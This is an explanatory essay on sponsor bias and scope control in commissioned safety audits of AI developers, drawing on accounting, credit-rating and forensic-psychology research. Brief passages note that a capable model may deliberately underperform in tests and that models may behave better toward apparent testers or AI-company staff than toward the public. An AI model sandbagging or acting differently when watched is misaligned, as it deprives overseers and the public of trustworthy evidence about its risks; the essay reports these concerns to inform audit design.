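# Sponsor bias and scope control in commissioned audits of AI developers

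## What a commissioned audit of an AI developer is

A commissioned audit of an AI developer is a review of the company's safety or security work by an outside body, on terms the two have agreed. The developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The auditor may examine, for example, whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the company's written account of a risk is sound.

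A commissioned audit of an AI developer involves three parties. The developer hires the auditor and is also the one under review, and the third party is everyone who relies on the published result but had no part in arranging the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal whose more than forty authors include staff of several auditing bodies, counts users, investors, insurers and policymakers in this third group. They usually have not seen the contract. An investor or a hospital buying software mostly wants less uncertainty before making a private decision. A regulator, or a rival company that has promised to hold back if others do, wants proof that the developer is keeping its word, which takes a more thorough audit.

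### Audit, evaluation, methodology review and certification

People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. Brundage and colleagues use it to mean a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets some standard. The result is usually a judgement in words. For example, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. METR added that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

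An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It measures a property of a model, a system or the organisation running it, and often produces a score, such as a model's score on a set of virology questions. An audit may draw on many evaluations, but a score alone gives no assurance about how a company manages its risks.

In a methodology review, the outsider checks whether the developer's tests measure what the developer thinks they measure, but runs no tests itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a biological-weapons test that may measure only general knowledge of microbiology. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one such review. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI retrained copies of it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside bodies have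 the computing power to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method instead. It changed the procedure in response to some recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others. A review of this kind can expose a badly designed test, but not a mistake the developer made while running a good one.

Certification is a formal statement that an organisation or product meets a published standard, normally for a limited period. Companies can have their information security certified under the ISO 27001 standard, and some AI developers already hire conventional security auditors. No comparable standard exists for the safety of advanced AI. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit entails.

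Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, makes another distinction, between generating facts and analysing evidence. A tester who attacks a model's safeguards produces new facts, while a reviewer who reads a company's risk report mostly weighs facts that the company produced. If those facts are wrong or incomplete, the reviewer can reason well and still reach a wrong conclusion. He finds it odd that papers on AI auditing so often treat the two tasks as one, since they require different skills and perhaps different organisations.

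### Who starts the review

Reviews also differ in who sets them going, and with that in who pays and how much the reviewer can see.

| Kind of review | Who starts it | Usual source of money | What the reviewer sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The developer | The developer's budget | Potentially everything | A company's internal audit team |
| Client-commissioned | The developer, by agreement with an outside body | Fees, free use of models, or the auditor's own donors | What the agreement allows | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
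| Government | A public institute, often by agreement with the developer | Taxpayers | What the developer and the institute negotiate | Tests of unreleased models by the British and American institutes |
| Uninvited | An outside group | Donors or the group itself | Public documents and products | The ratings site AI Lab Watch; the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute |

The line between government and commissioned audits is blurred. When a public institute tests an unreleased model with the developer's consent, the developer still has a say over access and timing, as it would in a commissioned audit, but doesn't pay for the work. Law can change this, since, as Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior*, an outsider can examine a system before its release only by invitation or by legal right. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits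 the developers who sign it to outside evaluation, provided they can find qualified assessors.

Uninvited reviewers have no client to answer to or to edit their work, but they have little evidence to go on. AI Lab Watch at first gave Google a poor mark for security because the company disclosed little about it. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. Such a reviewer must either mark companies down for not disclosing information, and risk being wrong, or guess, which rewards companies for hiding bad news.

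### One commission from start to finish

Suppose a developer is weeks from releasing a model and wants outside evidence on whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

**Choice of auditor.** The developer decides to have a review and then picks the reviewer. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members as engaging assessors "at the times and depths" most likely to produce a useful signal, and the developer judges what those are. Picking the reviewer also begins to set the scope. A developer that approaches biosecurity specialists has decided that these reviewers will not examine, for instance, how well it protects the model from theft.

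**Contract.** The two sides then negotiate terms, which are nearly always custom and confidential. They agree on the question, the version of the model, the time allowed, the handling of secrets and the right to publish. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It also states that no payment depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider this rule necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor may still suspect that future contracts or access depend on pleasing the client.

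**Access.** With black-box access, testers can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of its workings, such as the reasoning it writes out before answering. White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Access to internal documents, training data and staff is separate from these three levels. For the biological question, the testers would want a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests. If they test only the version with safeguards, a low score may mean that the model cannot answer the questions or only that the safeguards blocked its answers. OpenAI has supplied both versions to some testers. The Frontier Model Forum's general principle, however, is that assessors should receive only the minimum information they need.

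In an open-ended evaluation the auditor picks the methods, but practical limits can reduce the work without a change to the contract. In early 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that testing periods rarely exceeded a few weeks and often lasted only days. They also describe tight caps on the number of queries, and developers who updated a model halfway through testing, which made the earlier results useless.

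The auditor drafts a report of what it found. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what such a report should disclose, including the system under test, the tools the model could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities and the checks on the results. Brundage and colleagues also want the report to state which risks or kinds of information the auditor left out, and whether it did so because it lacked resources or was refused access.

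**Client review.** The developer reads the draft before it is published. This is reasonable because auditors make factual errors, and a report on biological weapons may contain details too dangerous to publish. Many contracts also give the developer a redaction right, the power to remove information before publication. Anthropic used such a right on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, though the reviewers could disclose that it had done so.

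**Publication.** The findings may appear in the auditor's own report, in a few lines of the developer's system card (the document that accompanies a new model), or nowhere. Some system cards mention outside testers without naming them. METR lets only the researchers involved in a study know which developer's unreleased model they are examining (METR, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot count the unpublished reviews. When the developer has another model some months later, it chooses again which auditors to use.

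### Who does this work in late 2026

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessment of the most advanced AI.

METR is the most visible of the nonprofits. It is funded mainly by donations and says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, although it uses significant free access to their models. It has been growing fast, and its *Updates* page records about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. During the year its staff evaluated models before release, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, studies how models behave and how they work internally.

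Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive their users or developers, began as a nonprofit project. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and that it had raised money from outside investors (Apollo Research, 2026). It still evaluates models for leading developers, while a separate arm builds tools for monitoring AI agents, aimed first at the companies leading in the development or use of agents. Some of the developers whose models it evaluates could therefore become customers for its products.

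Other commercial assessors tend to specialise. Irregular tests models' skill at cyberattacks, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break models' safeguards. The largest government assessor is the UK AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in early 2026. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far fewer resources. Both countries belong to a ten-member international network with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore (NAAIMES, 2026).

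### Why outsiders cannot simply check the result

Scientists usually cannot check a doubtful result from a commissioned audit by repeating the work, because the evidence is held inside the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, for the October assessment of Anthropic, METR's team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. A sceptical reader has none of this evidence and could not reconstruct it from Anthropic's public products.

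Brundage and colleagues expect the gap to widen. Developers may use their riskiest systems only in-house, or sell them only to selected customers. They also withhold some details that criminals could exploit. As systems grow more complex, it becomes harder to work out from a system's final answer how it got there, and a capable model may deliberately underperform in a test.

Even where outsiders can reach the model, repeating a test is not conclusive. The same input can produce different outputs, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes, and a system that passed last month may behave differently after an update. Researchers at Transluce found in August 2026 that models' answers also vary with who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but answers to apparent employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious. A model may therefore behave slightly better with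 an identifiable tester than with the public.

Readers of a commissioned audit must often take its conclusion on trust. Shlegeris calls the process "evidence-laundering", though not as an insult, because the auditor receives private facts and publishes a conclusion based on them. The public benefits by learning something that the company would never have published in full. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the auditor's judgement and the evidence the auditor received.

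### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor is independent in fact when only the evidence affects its judgement. It is independent in appearance when an informed outsider who knows its ties to the client would reasonably believe this. An auditor can have one kind of independence without the other. For example, a tester who owns shares in the developer may report honestly but still look compromised. A nonprofit that takes no fee appears independent, yet its staff may soften a sentence because they hope to see the next model early. Brundage and colleagues attribute this pressure to developers' control over future access.

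Readers can see only whether an auditor appears independent, so conflict-of-interest rules tend to cover ties that can be listed. Apollo Research, for example, removes from an evaluation anyone with a financial interest in the company concerned. Friendships are harder to list. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams, an arrangement known as embedded assessment. Apollo Research argued in the same month that outside testing needs this kind of access, because tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that began earlier in development. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to the Friday drinks find it difficult to criticise people who have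 almost become friends. He still insists that auditors need to talk to staff more than they need documents, even though this contact also erodes their independence.

A client can influence an audit's findings in two ways, neither of which requires anyone to lie. The first is through its support for the auditor, which may be a fee, free use of a model or the hope of another engagement. The second is through its control of scope, which includes the choice of question, the access and time the auditor gets, and deletions from the report. Either can happen without the other. An auditor that payment can't sway will still mislead readers if it saw only the safest part of the system, and an auditor with full access may still favor the company that pays it.

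## Sponsor bias: how the client's money can change a finding

Sponsor bias is a systematic tilt of published findings toward the interests of whoever supports the review, with money or otherwise. It can arise in four ways. First, the client may pick a lenient auditor. Competent auditors differ in how much doubt they tolerate before they object, so a client can use their past reports to choose one without ever discussing the result. Second, an auditor who began neutral may drift toward the client's view without noticing. Third, the auditor may knowingly soften a report to keep fees or access, for example by moving a serious flaw from the summary to an appendix. Fourth, the client may leave an unfavourable report unpublished.

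Sponsor bias requires dishonesty from the auditor only when the auditor knowingly softens a finding, and this becomes fraud when the auditor states something it knows to be false. An incompetent auditor misses flaws no matter who pays, so its errors aren't sponsor bias unless the client chose it for its incompetence. Averaging over many audits reduces random error, which occurs in both directions, but it doesn't remove sponsor bias, because that consistently pushes findings one way.

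A single report rarely reveals sponsor bias. In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on accounting firms that sold consulting to the companies they audited. The industry replied that nobody had evidence that consulting fees had tainted even one audit. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) say this standard of proof is wrong, because proving that fees tainted a particular audit is about as hard as proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer. To detect sponsor bias, researchers need to compare many audits that differ in who paid, or assign experts to sides at random.

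### Publishing the kindest of several honest reports

Tom McGuire, a former head of the credit-rating agency Moody's, said banks paid only for the ratings they wanted on the securities they sold. If Moody's disagreed, he said, a bank could adjust the numbers or try a competitor. Skreta and Veldkamp (2008) quote him in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* and use a mathematical model to show that this practice inflates published ratings even if every agency's own estimate is unbiased.

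Suppose a developer's true safety score is 60 out of 100, and each reviewer's score has its own normally distributed random error, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 10 points. The developer commissions two reports and publishes only the one with the higher score. That score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, but the gap has an expected size of 2σ/√π, so the published score is too high by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ, which makes it 65.6. With three reports the bias is 3σ/(2√π), or 0.85σ, and with five it is 1.16σ, according to a University of Washington table. With five reports, the published score therefore averages 71.6, even though no reviewer has done anything wrong.

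The same arithmetic applies to picking a lenient auditor. If auditors' habitual leniency varies with a spread of σ and the client knows each one's habits, it can hire the most lenient of five and gain 1.16σ from a single report, with no unpublished reports to discover.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. Reviewers who all rely on the same company documents will share some errors, so their findings will differ less and the client will gain less by choosing among them. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the tilt shrinks by a factor of √(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Readers could subtract the tilt if they knew how many reports the client had commissioned, but outsiders cannot count unpublished reviews of AI developers.

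Skreta and Veldkamp found that shopping for ratings helps an issuer only when agencies disagree. Agencies give simple assets similar ratings, so an issuer gains little by asking several. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, and Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that the bias appeared decades later because securities had become more complex. In their model, more competition among agencies makes the problem worse. Audits of AI developers probably resemble the complex case, because there is no agreed standard for rigor and honest auditors can easily disagree.

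### Future business as a stake in the client

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave the standard economic account of why auditors knowingly soften findings in two 1981 papers. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out her argument. DeAngelo assumed that an auditor's first year with a client costs more than later years, because the auditor has to learn how the client works. Rival auditors therefore bid less than the first year will cost them, a practice called low-balling, and expect to recover the loss later.

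For example, an auditor might spend $1 million on an audit in the first year and $700,000 in each later year, while charging $800,000 every year. It loses $200,000 in the first year and then earns $100,000 a year. If the client leaves after one year, the auditor never recovers the loss. DeAngelo called the later surplus a "client-specific quasi-rent", meaning income the auditor can earn only from this client. The risk of losing that income gives the client bargaining power, even if nobody mentions it.

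But an auditor that stays silent about a flaw may lose other clients if its silence comes to light. DeAngelo treated the income from those clients as a kind of bond that the auditor forfeits if caught, and concluded that auditors with many clients should be more independent than auditors with few.

The argument comes down to one inequality. An auditor who has found a serious flaw, and who cares only about money, reports it when

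pL > dV

Here p is the probability that outsiders later discover the auditor's silence, and L is what the auditor then loses, including other clients and any legal penalties. V is the present value of future business with this client, and d is how much a critical report raises the probability of losing that business. Suppose V is $2 million and a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points. Reporting the flaw then costs the auditor an expected $1 million. If outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering the silence, the auditor will report the flaw only if discovery would cost more than $20 million.

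An auditor that takes no fee still has a V. After METR's October assessment of Anthropic, for example, its staff knew a lot about the company's systems, and much of that knowledge would lose its value if Anthropic stopped inviting them. L may be small for a specialist auditor, because only a few companies train the most capable models. The other companies also benefit from favorable reports, so they have a reason to drop a lenient auditor only once its approval no longer convinces anyone.

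DeAngelo's account has weak points. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. Moore and colleagues report that later studies of whether larger firms resist pressure better were inconclusive. They add that a partner's career can depend on one client even when the firm's survival does not.

### What suppression does to a clean report

DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. An auditor can therefore be excellent at finding problems and still produce reports of little value, if the market doubts that it will disclose them.

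Suppose 20% of developers have a serious flaw, a competent auditor finds it 80% of the time, and auditors never raise a false alarm. The table shows the results of 1,000 audits, first with honest auditors and then with auditors who give a clean report in half the cases where they find a flaw.

| Outcome | Honest reporting | Half of detections suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw, clean report | 800 | 800 |
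| Flaw missed, clean report | 40 | 40 |
| Flaw found, clean report anyway | 0 | 80 |
| Flaw found and reported | 160 | 80 |
| Clean reports that conceal a flaw | 40 of 840, about 5% | 120 of 920, about 13% |

A clean report from honest auditors lowers the probability of a serious flaw from 20% to about 5%. If the auditors suppress half of their detections, a clean report lowers it only to 13%, and a reader who assumes they are honest will underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of nearly three. If they suppress every detection, a clean report leaves the probability at 20%.

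If developers instead shelve the 160 critical reports and publish nothing in their place, each clean report is still as reliable as before, and readers are misled only if they treat the absence of a report as harmless. The damage grows if those developers then hire a second auditor. If the second auditor's misses are independent of the first's, 32 of the 160 developers will get a clean report, and the share of clean reports that miss a flaw will rise to about 8%.

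### Moral seduction

In DeAngelo's account, the auditor knows about the flaw and decides whether to mention it. Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is the exception. They use the term "moral seduction" for pressures that build up gradually and slant the conclusions of professionals who still believe they are objective.

Psychology research suggests several ways a client's money can change an audit finding. People examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence, usually without realising it. They are also more willing to endorse someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves, which matters because an auditor's job is to approve or reject the client's figures. People who must justify themselves to an audience whose opinions they know tend to move toward those opinions.

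The slant can then grow from year to year. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor first lets a borderline accounting practice pass. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth, both are hiding what they did. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, not an established history, of how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An AI auditor who reviews successive models for the same developer could become more lenient in the same way, for instance by accepting an incomplete test once and then finding it awkward to reject the same gap in the next model's test.

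If moral seduction is common, penalties will be less effective than DeAngelo's inequality implies, because an auditor who sincerely believes that a flaw is minor never weighs the risk of being caught hiding it.

### Experiments on auditors and advisers

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested for sponsor bias in 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases to which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in the case had hired them as its external auditor, and the others read that they worked for an outside investor considering the company. Nine participants later withdrew their answers.

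The auditors working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases on average, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). The two groups' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not statistically significantly. Moore and colleagues also varied whether participants judged the company's figures before or after working out their own. The order made no significant difference, so this result doesn't support the worry that auditors are easier to sway when they start from the client's figures.

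This is modest evidence. The cases were hypothetical, and the experiment had no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from extra caution on the investor's behalf. But the participants had good reason to guard against bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The second experiment tested whether people can set a bias aside when they are paid to be accurate. The researchers put 112 volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each, and gave everyone the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first reported to their clients. The researchers then asked them for a private, impartial estimate of the company's value and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The panel of eight accounting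 and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million.

The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Both groups knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. The sellers' advisers thought it had raised theirs by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million, which together accounts for about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

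Some advisers received a fixed $9, some shared in the client's result, and some could receive up to $10 of future business if the client chose to award it. How they were paid had no significant effect on their private estimates. This is weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because the experiment spread 56 advisers over six groups and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In the third experiment, every adviser received a fixed $9, and the researchers varied how well advisers knew their clients. Some never met their client, some sat beside the client, and some chatted with the client for a few minutes first. The sellers' advisers again gave higher private estimates than the buyers' advisers, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Advisers who never met their client leaned $1.4 million in the client's favour, and the others leaned $3.5 million, but this difference could be due to chance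 (p = 0.11). When offered a bet, 57% of the advisers bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were that close.

These results suggest that taking a client's side can bias people even when their pay does not depend on the outcome. If so, an AI auditor that refuses fees removes one source of pressure but may still come to favour the developer. The laboratory advisers differed from auditors, however, because they had a client to help before anyone asked them to be impartial. As Moore and colleagues acknowledge, the advisers may also have repeated their public figures in private just to be consistent, and none of them faced punishment for fraud. An experiment with practising forensic experts has since found a similar bias, and field studies of pollution audits give more direct evidence about the effect of payment.

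### When reputation keeps auditors honest

The main objection is that clients pay auditors for their credibility, and an auditor who bends to clients will soon lose it. Gunther and Moore (2002), writing at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, made this argument in *Auditing the Auditors*. They pointed to the market's successful record of disciplining ineffective auditors and warned policymakers against rules that raise costs unnecessarily.

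Some evidence supports the idea that reputation gives auditors a reason to do good work. In a doctoral thesis at Bocconi University, Erinc and a co-author found that companies prefer auditors who do better in inspections by the US audit regulator. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) concludes that US audit quality seems to have reached historic highs, judging by how rarely public companies have to make material corrections to their accounts. However, that measure misses errors that nobody caught. Both studies also describe a market with public inspections and legal penalties, so neither shows what reputation would achieve alone.

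Arthur Andersen had an enormous reputation to lose, yet it approved the accounts of Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and then those of Enron. Andersen had an internal group meant to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group on Enron. The market punished Andersen too late to protect the investors who had relied on its reports. Moore and colleagues argue that a client's displeasure is immediate and certain, while exposure of a bad audit is distant and may never come.

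McLennan and Park (2003), in *The Market for Liars*, calculate what an auditor's reputation is worth. In their model, an honest auditor earns a fee f each year and values next year's dollar at δ of today's, so its future fees are worth δf/(1−δ). If the chance of exposure is p, the smallest bribe it would accept is pδf/(1−δ). With δ at 0.9, future fees are worth nine years' income. The smallest acceptable bribe is then four and a half years of fees if the chance of exposure is 50%, but about two months of fees if the chance is 2%.

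McLennan and Park found that honest auditors can charge more only while they are fairly scarce. As their number grows, the premium eventually falls and they have less to lose by taking a bribe. Past a certain point, the honest part of the market cannot survive. Skreta and Veldkamp reached a similar conclusion about competition by a different argument, so simply adding more AI auditors may not reduce sponsor bias.

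Reputation can therefore deter auditors from knowingly softening a finding when the hidden flaw is likely to surface soon, outsiders can tell that the auditor kept quiet about it, and the people who wrote the report stand to lose more than the client's business is worth. It has much less effect on drift, which the auditor doesn't notice, or on reports that the client shelves.

Reviews of AI developers meet these conditions poorly. In McLennan and Park's model, an investigation follows whenever a client fails, and it reveals whether the auditor lied. AI has no routine investigation of this kind. If an auditor calls a 5% risk of catastrophe negligible, there is a 95% chance that no catastrophe happens and the report looks correct. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the outcome is known.

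An auditor's incentives also depend on whose approval it needs. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare auditing in nine industries in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). They describe auditors chosen by the company under audit as "lenient for re-selection", and expect publicly appointed ones to compete on quality. These are idealised types taken from the auditing literature, and they note that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of their own, such as consulting work. Donor funding can also change an auditor's incentives. METR relies mainly on donations, so it could lose more by forfeiting its donors' trust than by displeasing any one developer. But it also needs developers to give it access, and donors might stop funding an auditor that no developer would admit.

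## The allegiance effect among retained experts

The allegiance effect is the tendency of an expert's judgement to move toward the side that retained the expert. Forensic psychology is a good place to look for it because courts often hear two psychologists, one hired by each side, disagree about the same person, and researchers can compare their conclusions.

### Opposing experts in real trials

Some American states let a court confine a sex offender in a mental hospital after his prison sentence ends, if it considers him likely to offend again. The psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini, with colleagues, collected the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) scores that opposing experts had given the same offenders in such trials in Texas. To score the PCL-R, an evaluator reads the offender's records, usually interviews him, and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items, such as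 superficial charm or lack of remorse, so the maximum score is 40.

In the 23 trials with a score from each side, the state's experts gave an average of about 26 points and the defence's experts about 18. Two trained evaluators should differ by more than six points because of measurement error in fewer than one case in twenty, but in 14 of the 23 trials the state's expert was more than six points higher. Evaluators in Texas treated a score of 30 or more as a sign of psychopathy. In eight trials the state's expert scored the offender at 30 or more and the defence's expert scored him below 30, and the reverse never happened.

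Neither side's scores matched those of neutral raters. In *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (2012), Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues had two independent raters rescore 44 offenders whom opposing experts had already scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.95 with each other, but only 0.29 with the state's experts and 0.14 with the defence's. The raters also gave higher scores than either side's experts, so a court could not have arrived at the raters' scores by averaging the two sides'. However, the raters worked only from files, and interviews might have changed their scores.

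These field studies cannot show that working for a side changed an expert's judgment. Defence lawyers in Texas often asked more than one psychologist for a preliminary opinion before hiring one, and the court never heard from those they passed over. If some psychologists score more strictly than others, and the state hires strict ones while the defence hires lenient ones, the same gap appears even if no psychologist changes how they score. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call this a selection effect, and reserve "allegiance effect" for a change that occurs after a side has hired the expert.

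Experts also select themselves by choosing which requests to accept. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whether they would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court in death penalty cases. About two thirds would work for any of them. Another 9% would work only for the defence, or only for the defence and the court, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. None would work only for the prosecution. A fifth would refuse all such cases, and they also tended to oppose the death penalty more strongly. The psychologists who remain available are therefore, on average, more favourable to the death penalty than the profession as a whole.

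### The 2013 experiment

To separate selection from influence, a researcher has to randomly assign experts to sides. Murrie, Boccaccini, Lucy Guarnera and Katrina Rufino did this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013).

The researchers emailed forensic psychologists and psychiatrists around the United States, offering two days of free training on two risk instruments. In return, the experts would come back a few weeks later to score case files, at $100 a file, for what the invitation described as an out-of-state justice system. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people from 15 states took the training and 108 of them returned.

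Each expert then spent about 15 minutes with a retired attorney working for the researchers. He told some experts that he represented a public defender service and others that he worked for a special prosecution unit. As a defender, he remarked that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. As a prosecutor, he said that his office brought to trial only a select group of offenders who were more likely than others to reoffend. In both roles he hinted at more paid work if the job went well. There was no real client, and a research grant funded the $400 that experts received for the day.

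The experts all received files on the same four offenders, though they believed they were dividing up a much larger batch. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the files contained real court, police and prison records, earlier psychological evaluations, and an interview transcript that the researchers had made up from the records. Three of the offenders had abused children and the fourth had attacked adults. The researchers included one offender who was very low in psychopathy to see whether the allegiance effect would shrink when scores had little room to fall, and it did somewhat.

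Besides the PCL-R, the experts used the Static-99R, which estimates a man's risk of committing another sexual offence from recorded facts such as his age and past convictions. Its maximum score is 12. The researchers discarded data from four experts who saw through the deception. The final analysis compared 50 experts who thought they worked for the prosecution with 49 who thought they worked for the defence.

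In each of the three main cases, the prosecution's experts scored the offender about three points higher on the PCL-R than the defence's experts did. Differences on the Static-99R were mostly in the same direction but smaller. They were statistically significant in only one of the four cases, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a blog post that draws on correspondence with the researchers.

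The usual measure of such a gap is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores within each group typically spread by 3.5 points, a gap of three points gives a d of about 0.85, the largest effect in the experiment. At that size, if scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert gives a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts. The master's thesis *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives the range of d for each instrument, and the last row of the table converts d into a probability.

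| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size, d | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Opposing pairs in which the prosecution's expert scored higher by more than two standard errors of measurement | 29% | 18% to 20% |
| Chance that a random prosecution expert scores higher than a random defence expert (50% if retention has no effect) | About 65% to 73% | About 54% to 62% |

Two standard errors on the PCL-R is six points. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that a gap of that size in the prosecution's favour should occur in fewer than 3% of pairs.

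The experiment cannot show how many experts favoured their side, because each of them scored the files for one side only. A three-point gap could mean that every expert's scores shifted a little or that some experts' scores shifted a lot. The researchers ruled out a handful of grossly biased experts as the cause. UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*, from Murrie's own university, says that not every expert showed bias but that most opposing pairs differed by more than chance would explain. Scores from the two sides still overlapped heavily. For one offender, the prosecution's experts gave scores from about 12 to 35 points and the defence's from about 17 to 34. Neither experience nor attitudes to sex offenders predicted which experts would favour their side.

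The experiment doesn't show that pay influenced the experts, although UVA Health also suggests it did. Both groups received the same fee and the same hint of future work. They differed in whom they thought they were helping and in what the lawyer told them. The researchers also didn't include a group working for a neutral party, so the results don't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

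### Why more judgement leaves more room for bias

An expert needs to score only three of the PCL-R's 20 items one step higher than an opposing expert would to produce a three-point difference. Many items leave room for this because they depend on how the evaluator reads a man's behaviour, such as whether he is glib or feels remorse, and a 1 may be as defensible as a 2. Each score looks reasonable on its own, so the bias shows only in the total. The Static-99R leaves less room for judgement, because two people who read the same criminal record will usually count the same convictions.

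Other evidence fits this explanation. In real trials, opposing experts agreed more closely on the Static-99, the earlier version of the instrument, than on the PCL-R (0.64 against 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement). CONCEPT Professional Training's *Why Do Forensic Experts Disagree?* reports more generally that instruments with explicit scoring rules give more consistent results in practice than those that rely on an overall impression.

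Experts can report the same score differently even when strict rules govern the scoring. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 evaluators and found that their ways of reporting the same score differed with the side they usually worked for. Those who worked for the prosecution were far more likely to favour comparing an offender with a high-risk group, which makes the score look more alarming. The survey did not assign evaluators to sides, so selection could explain this difference. It still shows that choosing a comparison group can require judgement even when the scoring is mechanical. An AI auditor who records a model's score on a fixed set of questions must likewise decide what to compare that score with.

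### Clear evidence and ambiguous evidence

The quality of the evidence also affects how far an expert can favour the side that retained them. In an experiment published in 2016, Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter found this bias when the evidence was not blatantly flawed. Palo Alto University's summary of the experiment has a misleading title, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*.

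One hundred experts on the suggestibility of witnesses reviewed a police interview with a five-year-old girl in a simulated abuse case. Each expert was randomly assigned a request from the prosecution or the defence, and an interview with mildly or highly suggestive questions. The experts then described what they would concentrate on in court. Both sides' experts concentrated on the faults of the highly suggestive interview. With the mildly suggestive interview, the prosecution's experts gave more attention to its strengths, while the defence's experts still looked for weaknesses. Short puts the difference between the two sides' shares of statements favouring the prosecution at d = 0.84.

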